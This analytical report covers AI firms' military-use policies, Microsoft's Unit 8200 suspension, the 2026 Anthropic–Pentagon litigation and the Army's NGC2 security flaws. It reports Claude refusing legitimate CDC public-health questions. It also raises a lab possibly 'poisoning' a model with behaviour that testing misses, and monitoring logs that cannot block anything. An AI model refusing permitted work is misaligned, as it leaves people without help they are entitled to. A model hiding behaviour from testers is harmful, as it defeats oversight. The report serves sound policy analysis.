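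The wider reading is more convincing for armed drones, because the weapon cannot carry out a spoken order without the model. Shoker similarly calls the trigger the least AI-like part of an AI weapon. She also recalls that in 2018 Google described its object-detection software for Project Maven as "non-offensive". That may have been a fair description of the software alone, but it left out what the Pentagon might do with the objects the software detected.

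Whether a policy covers the voice model can depend on the policy's exact verb. Anthropic's standard ban on "the design or use of weapons" would cover the model fairly clearly if the drones were armed, because commanders would be using it to operate the drones. It would be less clear whether a ban on building weapons applied.

According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, several defence officials had doubts about putting generative AI into weapons. They told Bloomberg that it should only translate commands and should not control how the drones behave. This division is sensible because people can check a translation. The software could read its instructions back to the commander and wait for confirmation before the drones move. Requiring this would probably protect more people than agreeing on a definition of a weapon.

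OpenAI would also struggle to enforce whichever reading it chose, because it cannot monitor or switch off a model that a firm runs on its own computers. It could still end the partnership, refuse to work with the firm again or go to court over any terms the firm had accepted. But these measures would only deter a firm that values the relationship or that a court can reach.

*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* describes the Chinese military as a user of Meta's Llama. Meta did not intend that use when it opened the model to American defence users.

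### Vague wording and the case for flexibility

Shoker thinks the companies keep their policies vague on purpose, to preserve "optionality" for their leaders. A company with a precise rule has to turn down a contract that breaks it or change the rule in public, while a company with a vague rule can take the contract and decide later what the rule meant. In the drone trial, OpenAI could have defended its involvement under the narrow reading of its policy or withdrawn under the wider one, without changing the text.

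Shoker finds the same problem in OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon, which rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". She expects OpenAI to allow its models to be part of such a weapon as long as they do not "direct" it. She also criticises Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to fully autonomous weapons largely because the technology is not yet reliable enough. The company's limit could therefore move as the models improve.

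Shoker left OpenAI in June 2025 and relies only on public reporting, so her account of its leaders' motives is an informed opinion. She does not report what they said to each other about the policy. The wording could also be vague because the people who wrote it did not know which military uses would arise, or could not agree about them. She has stronger support for her argument that neither the public nor the companies' own employees can tell what the policies allow.

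The companies have a reasonable case for flexibility. In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced Google's 2025 change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis argue that AI has grown from a specialist research topic into a technology countless organisations build on. They also believe that democracies should lead its development and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google now asks whether a particular project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks.

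One drawback of a total ban on military use is that it would stop an army from using a model to translate for refugees or defend a hospital's network. Google wrote its list in 2018, when it could not have anticipated what language models would do, and it said then that it would adapt its approach as it learned. Anthropic's criteria reflect the fact that intelligence agencies differ greatly in their legal powers and oversight, so a single rule would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

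These are reasons to judge cases individually, but not reasons to keep the judgements private. Courts and tax authorities also apply general rules to unexpected cases, and they publish many of their rulings so that people know how the rules apply. OpenAI could announce, for example, that firms may use its models to pass spoken orders to unarmed drones but not to armed ones. It would lose some freedom to change its mind quietly, but Shoker objects to that freedom. Some contract details must stay secret, but a company can usually describe the kind of use it permits without revealing them.

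Military customers would benefit from clearer rules too. Yotam Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, points out that a security agency takes a risk when it depends on a private company that can withdraw its service. He argues in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025) that transparent policies could protect human rights, national security and the companies' own business. The case he studied is one of the few in which a technology company has publicly enforced its terms against an army.

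### Microsoft's suspension of services to Unit 8200

In 2022, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, began storing intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed this in a joint investigation on 6 August 2025. According to their account, as summarised in TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and Microsoft employees then worked closely with Israeli military contractors to build a separate, secure area of Azure. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit meant to store.

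Intelligence officers told journalists that Unit 8200 could store millions of calls a day and that the recordings had helped guide air strikes. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, although it is unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit.

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli business, after employee protests and earlier press reports, and missed the phone calls. It interviewed dozens of staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms or that anyone had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own cloud, so these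 limits do not explain why the review missed them.

The investigation in August gave Microsoft precise allegations to check, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers read Microsoft's financial records, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the unit's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They could confirm that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, but could not listen to calls or see how analysts used these services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access, an admission that enforcement had depended on outsiders.

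On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Smith said publicly that the company had found evidence for "elements" of the newspaper's reporting. But *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) cites sources who said Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms of service.

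Microsoft acted on its rule against the mass surveillance of civilians. It did not find that Unit 8200 had used Azure to choose targets, and it could hardly have established this without looking at the unit's data. A supplier can sometimes recognise mass surveillance from how much storage a customer uses, but a list of targets takes up almost no space and would probably not stand out in billing records.

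The ministry kept other Azure services, including AI for translation, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) quotes the organisation's Deborah Brown, who called the suspension an important first step and urged Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington's findings did not change after September. Microsoft is now strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts and has opened an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries. This review could be important because the staff who know most about a military customer's work may not be free to tell head office about it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens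 rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli branch was open enough with headquarters. The head of the branch left in May 2026.

The suspension may have done little to stop the surveillance. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the suspension and backed up its data, and that the army had lost no operational capability. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel under the government's Nimbus programme, which was meant to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. Globes reports that the defence ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when it renews at the end of 2026, mainly for simple applications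 such as desktop software.

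## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer and seems to have lost little more than part of that customer's business. Anthropic lost more by holding to its limits. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier's product from defence systems and from contractors' defence work. A court in California has since ruled for Anthropic, and an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different statute, has sided with the Pentagon.

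### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a special version, Claude Gov, through its partners. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the uncontested facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

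Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They also allowed weapons development, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the conservative site RedState's account of the later appeal ruling. If so, the terms allowed more than Anthropic's public page on exceptions, which rules out the design and use of weapons. Anthropic kept two bans throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on "lethal autonomous warfare".

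In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for office work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this request a general rule when his AI strategy required the "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In practice, the clause means that the Pentagon's lawyers judge first what is lawful, and a supplier that disagrees has no separate ban in its contract to rely on.

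Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements and purchases. A language model might turn these into a profile of every adult in the country, which no team of analysts could do. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Better models might remove that objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

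Anthropic's position was also partly moral. The company said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A defence ministry might welcome a supplier's advice about reliability but still object to having to fight according to the supplier's values.

Two episodes added to the Pentagon's suspicion. Michael later declared that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive also questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState reports that press articles in the court file identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Judge Lin found no evidence showing whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to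 that use.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to get Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as too dangerous to buy in one case and as essential in the other. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

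The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements for airlines. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

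Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon could have simply ended its contracts with Anthropic and bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked supply chain statute rather than ordinary procurement channels. This mattered to Anthropic because the designation also affected its other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it 50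 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Meanwhile, the government kept using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon relied on them in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding and fixing software flaws.

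### The agreements with other suppliers

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". OpenAI was a rival that had taken over his customer that day, so his description is weak evidence of what it had agreed to.

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight suppliers, including OpenAI, for its classified networks. Hegseth's January order applied to all new AI contracts, so these agreements presumably contain the "any lawful use" clause, though suppliers may have negotiated additions.

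With this many suppliers, the Pentagon depends less on any one of them. A single lab also has a harder time keeping a particular use of AI out of the military, as Maven's move off Claude suggests. A limit would hold only if every capable supplier insisted on it or a law imposed it on them all.

### What the contracts prohibit

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security work, including three limits it says are in its Pentagon contracts. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these limits, and the table compares them with the terms Anthropic fought to keep.

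| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses in general | Would accept most of them | Covered by the January order | Restates the law |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "mass domestic surveillance" | Contractual ban, but "mass" needs a definition |
| Autonomous weapons | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | Contractual ban, but the verb "direct" may narrow OpenAI's |
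| Automated decisions | No separate limit in the dispute | No "high-stakes automated decisions" | Contractual ban, but "high-stakes" needs a definition |
| Controls in the software | Refusals trained into the model, and a log of risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | A "safety layer", according to Amodei's memo | Technical control |

The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits but punished Anthropic for its own, even though OpenAI's list is longer. OpenAI's limits may restrict the Pentagon less than they seem to. For example, if its contract defined mass surveillance as surveillance that current law already forbids, the ban would only restate the law and would allow Amodei's example of lawfully purchased records. The short summary defines none of its terms, so it does not settle this. The ban on autonomous weapons may be just as narrow if Sarah Shoker is right about the verb "direct".

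The two companies also describe their own role differently. OpenAI says in its principles that companies like it should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". The Pentagon may have found this easier to accept than Anthropic's public refusal, even if the two lists had meant the same thing. Judge Lin later found that Anthropic's publicity contributed greatly to its punishment.

Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. This contradicts RedState's account of the special terms for the Pentagon. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's standard policy, which applies to contractors without a special agreement and does prohibit weapons work.

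Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its limits once it had delivered the model. Judge Lin described them as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a deployed model or switch it off. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the feature cannot block anything. If an officer used Claude Gov to help run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak or a newspaper. Its one real technical control is to train the model, before delivery, to refuse certain requests. That training became the central issue in the appeals court.

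None of these limits would have prevented the strike on the lorry depot. An officer decides whether to strike, so the target-ranking program does not wage autonomous war or direct a weapon. OpenAI's ban on high-stakes automated decisions comes closest, but it would apply only if four minutes of human review did not count as a real decision. Both companies set their limits at fully autonomous weapons, while the military already uses their models for recommendations that people approve.

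### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The relevant statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that a global supply chain left military computers open to attack. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" them. Pentagon instructions from 2012 gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries.

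Judge Lin concluded that the statute covers covert acts, and that Anthropic had instead told the Pentagon openly which uses it would not allow. In her view, asking questions or insisting on its terms does not make a supplier an adversary.

The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger. In a memo on 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the Pentagon produced no evidence to rebut it. By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it. Judge Lin was unconvinced, because many software suppliers could do the same with an update. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version of Claude before they approve it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other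 "black box" model. Testing might well miss a behaviour that a lab had deliberately hidden, but that concern applies to every lab.

The ruling's free-speech finding has the widest reach. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for speaking on public issues, and Judge Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for doing so. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The two limits, by contrast, had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work.

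The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin thought the government's own filings undermined this claim. The government had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed, which implied that accepting the clause would not have prevented the government's action against the company.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that protect suppliers from a hasty decision. The statute requires it to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but its letters did not discuss this. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Judge Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the ban took effect.

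The judge did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to choose its suppliers. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the other designation, which was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. 4713. The court had already refused to suspend the ban in April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that when it did so, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

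On 25 September the same three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the ban, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious changes, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious changes, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
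| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a chance to respond | Before the ban | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The majority's reasoning depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which denies users functions that the model could otherwise perform. The majority concluded that this training manipulates the product's design and operation. The National Law Review explains that, for these judges, the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons. Judge Katsas accepted that Anthropic had acted "with noble intentions", but thought its restrictions made manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk.

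The majority then explained why this mattered in war. Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", according to the opinion as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is compatible with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its terms technologically, because Anthropic cannot control a model the Pentagon is already running but does decide how to train the next one.

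The evidence that Claude had failed the government was weaker. The majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. In California, the government repeatedly raised an example from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusal was probably a side effect of the protections against biological weapons that the labs' safety frameworks call for, because a public health researcher's question about a pathogen can look much like a terrorist's.

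The difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" can explain why the courts disagreed about the designations, but not why they disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the ban. It noted that Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. This is good evidence that the Pentagon cared most about the contract term. But a disagreement over a term would normally end with the customer buying elsewhere. Judge Lin's explanation better accounts for the severity of the response, especially the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

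The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed a "clean break", because checking each use of Claude separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain. The majority doubted that the ban had badly damaged Anthropic's reputation, since the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion.

### The dissent and the appeal

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only hostile or deceptive conduct, because the phrase follows sabotage and malicious changes in a list. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific items before it. For example, a rule against bringing "knives, guns or other objects" into a courtroom would not normally cover an umbrella. Judge Henderson warned that contractors would now have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

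Her reading is the more natural one for a law on supply chain security. If any deliberate limit on a product counts as manipulation, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add very little. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute had "an adversary", and presumably meant something by the change. But Congress could extend the law to more people without broadening the definition of the offence. It may have wanted to cover a dishonest American supplier as well as a foreign spy.

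On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported for Law360 that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, on the grounds that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That argument is hard to accept, because two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted, and the ruling could affect any company that sells technology to the government.

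Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026) thinks this request is likely to succeed. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* notes that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California injunction prevents the government from enforcing the wider ban. Contractors may still use Claude for civilian customers, though the line between civilian and defence work is unclear. The National Law Review gives the example of an accounting tool built on Claude that indirectly supports a defence contract. Some firms may remove Anthropic's products altogether to avoid having to decide which uses are allowed.

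### The military's case against supplier limits

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer, quoted by the institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Anthropic's board the way they can remove a president who fights a war badly.

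There is also a practical argument about dependence. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks, and for a time Claude was part of the Pentagon's main targeting system. Once officers have built their routines around a model, its supplier gains influence that isn't written into any contract, because it can decide what the next version will refuse or decline to provide one. The Pentagon was determined to move away from Claude, but doing so took months, and an army could face the same problem in the middle of a war.

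Michael made the point more bluntly on CNBC, asking "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" If those firms cannot use a model for weapons work, it is of limited use to the Pentagon.

These arguments are strong against a supplier that interferes during an operation, but weaker against a limit that both sides know in advance. A commander who has to call the supplier for permission has lost control of the timing, and a model that unexpectedly refuses an order could get people killed. But if the Pentagon already knows that Claude is not for autonomous weapons, it can buy something else for that purpose, much as it would not fly an aircraft beyond the manufacturer's limits. Anthropic's argument about reliability was a warning of this kind, while its argument about surveillance rested on a judgement about what democratic governments should do.

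Dependence on one supplier is also a reason to use several and to test replacements before they are needed. The agreements in May were a step in this direction, and the Pentagon could have made them without treating Anthropic as a security threat.

### Whether the ruling penalises safeguards

The military objects most to limits that a lab trains into a model, because they can fail unpredictably. An officer may have a permitted request refused because it resembles a forbidden one. But these are also the only limits a lab can rely on in a classified system, where it cannot see what users do. A ban written only into the contract is easier for the military to plan for, but also much easier to ignore.

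The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives labs a reason to choose the weaker kind of safeguard. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a pathogen, and under the majority's reading all such training could count as manipulation. The Pentagon would still have to find that a model posed a national security risk before excluding it, so most labs have little to fear while they stay on good terms with the government. A lab that wants to keep a safeguard the government opposes is at greater risk of exclusion.

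Groups with little else in common took Anthropic's side, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, whose companies stood to gain from the ban. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the CCIA, a technology trade association, objects that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. The National Law Review points out that an ordinary software company might count as a risk because it can cut off a customer that does not pay.

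The Pentagon's supporters could answer that the ruling does not affect civilian safeguards. A lab can train one model for the public and another, with fewer refusals, for the armed forces, as Anthropic had partly done with Claude Gov. This would solve the problem of the health agency's blocked questions. But it would also give the version with the fewest built-in limits to the customer able to do the most damage with it, on networks where the lab could not monitor the results.

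### Why contracts cannot replace public rules

The two rulings support Brianna Rosen's view that contracts are a poor substitute for law. The courts decided how the Pentagon may treat a supplier that objects to the use of its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but not whether the Pentagon may use AI for those purposes. Even if Anthropic had won both cases, the Pentagon could still have bought the same capabilities from a company without Anthropic's limits.

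A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without telling anyone. Neither the Americans whose records an agency might analyse nor the people who might be near a target had any part in the talks between Amodei and Michael. The public learned what the limits were largely because the talks failed and the dispute went to court. If Anthropic had quietly given way in February, few people outside the two organisations would have known what it had conceded.

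A law would apply to every supplier, including firms that adapt open models and so do not need a frontier lab's permission. It would also address Thayer's objection to a private veto, because elected officials would set the limit. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and the dispute has prompted bills in Congress.

The main difficulty with Rosen's position is that Congress may take years to act or may decide not to restrict the Pentagon. In the meantime, a supplier's terms may be the only limit on a lawful but dangerous use. This is a good reason to let labs keep such terms, but it does not make them adequate, since even the terms that Anthropic risked its government business to defend would have allowed the strike on the lorry depot.

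## Anduril, Palantir and the US Army's battlefield network

The Anthropic cases concerned a lab's control over its own model. Much can also go wrong in the software around a model, and defence-technology firms usually build that software. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an unusually well-documented example. It is a network of radios, computers and applications that shows commanders where their own forces and the enemy are, and helps them plan and order attacks. Anduril leads one of the two teams that built prototypes, and Palantir is on that team. In a September 2025 memo, an Army official warned that an enemy might get into Anduril's prototype and stay there undetected. The memo became public because the trade publication Breaking Defense obtained it.

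### How the Army bought the prototype

In July 2025, Anduril won a $99.6 million agreement to build a prototype for the Army. *Next Generation Command and Control prototype to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2025) lists Palantir, Microsoft, Striveworks, Govini and Research Innovations among Anduril's partners. Lockheed Martin leads the other team.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, divides NGC2 into four layers: radios and satellite links that move data, computers that store it, a shared data layer that includes AI tools and makes the data available to applications, and the applications that soldiers and commanders use to work with it. The invented target-ranking program would be one of these applications. It would get its intelligence reports through the network, and the officer would open its list on the same network.

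The Army wanted the system quickly. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, General James Rainey describes a new relationship with industry, built on "shared purpose, speed, and trust". The Army used an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. It also rated the prototype's technical risk as low, partly because Anduril was expanding earlier work. That rating seems to concern whether the team could build the system, rather than how easily an enemy could break into it.

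Zach Kramer, who runs Anduril's mission command office, said the company was not waiting to "create some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Commercial software firms often work this way, and GAO found that the Army's use of soldiers' feedback generally matched the practice of leading companies. But unfinished software that carries orders to fire can do far more damage than an unfinished office program.

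### What the memo found

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September 2025. Chiulli was the prototype's authorising official, responsible for judging whether it was secure enough to operate. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025) gives the fullest account of the findings.

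Any authorised user of the NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, regardless of their security clearance or whether they needed access. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2 control* explains that the prototype lacked role-based access control, which limits users to what their job requires. It also kept no log of users' actions, so the Army could not trace someone who misused classified information.

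The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. The larger counts may overstate the risk, because code scans often flag weaknesses that no attacker could use, but the applications were on the platform before anyone had checked.

Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk". The memo also criticised the team's "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

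Faults like these could make the strike on the lorry depot more likely and harder to investigate. An intruder might plant a false report of rocket launchers, which could lead even an excellent language model to recommend the wrong target. Without logs, the army might never find out who had opened or changed the report. A lab could test its model for every harm in its safety framework and still miss these faults, because they lie outside the model.

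### What the firms and the Army replied

Anduril called the published account "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program", and said the team had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development.

Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". It also cited its authorisations at Impact Levels 5 and 6, according to GuruFocus' *Palantir falls on Army memo flagging security risks in battlefield system*. These are Pentagon security levels for cloud services that hold sensitive or secret data. Palantir may well have been right about its own product, but Chiulli had rated the whole battlefield platform and the applications on it, and other parts could still have been insecure.

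Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the Army's streamlined security process had helped it find the problems quickly and put "mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He told Reuters on 3 October that the teams had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Army officials also said these measures had let a mid-September exercise go ahead "without delay".

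The Army can reasonably argue that its process worked. An official examined an early prototype, wrote a blunt assessment and got results. Officials might write less bluntly if they expected every memo to end up in the press.

Even so, the evidence that the repairs worked came from the Army and its suppliers, all of whom had reasons to play down the problem. Garciga's most specific claim concerned flaws in applications. The replies included much less about access control and logging, which affected the whole platform. Army leaders did discuss access management at a conference later that month, and GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that they considered it essential to the network.

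The signs from 2026 are better. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the network had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, the Army official in charge of modernising command and control, said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command had also spent a year assessing the network's defences. During one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

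Other parts of the network still needed work. Some soldiers temporarily lost access because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. After an exercise in early 2026, Army testers listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for later tests, according to GAO.

The Army is nevertheless expanding the network. In October 2026 it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units, starting with I Corps (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

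### What the public could have learned without the memo

Anduril published an article about the prototype on 30 September 2025, 25 days after Chiulli signed the memo. The company reported that soldiers had fired 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson in Colorado, and that the crew using the new software fired within seconds while a crew with older equipment struggled with delays. These results are useful evidence of speed, but they could not have shown whether an enemy might get into the software.

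The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) publishes more critical assessments. The list of Army programmes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes trucks, radars and body armour, but not NGC2. The omission was probably not improper, because Anduril's prototype was less than three months old when that fiscal year ended. Still, soldiers had fired live artillery with the system months before the office published the report.

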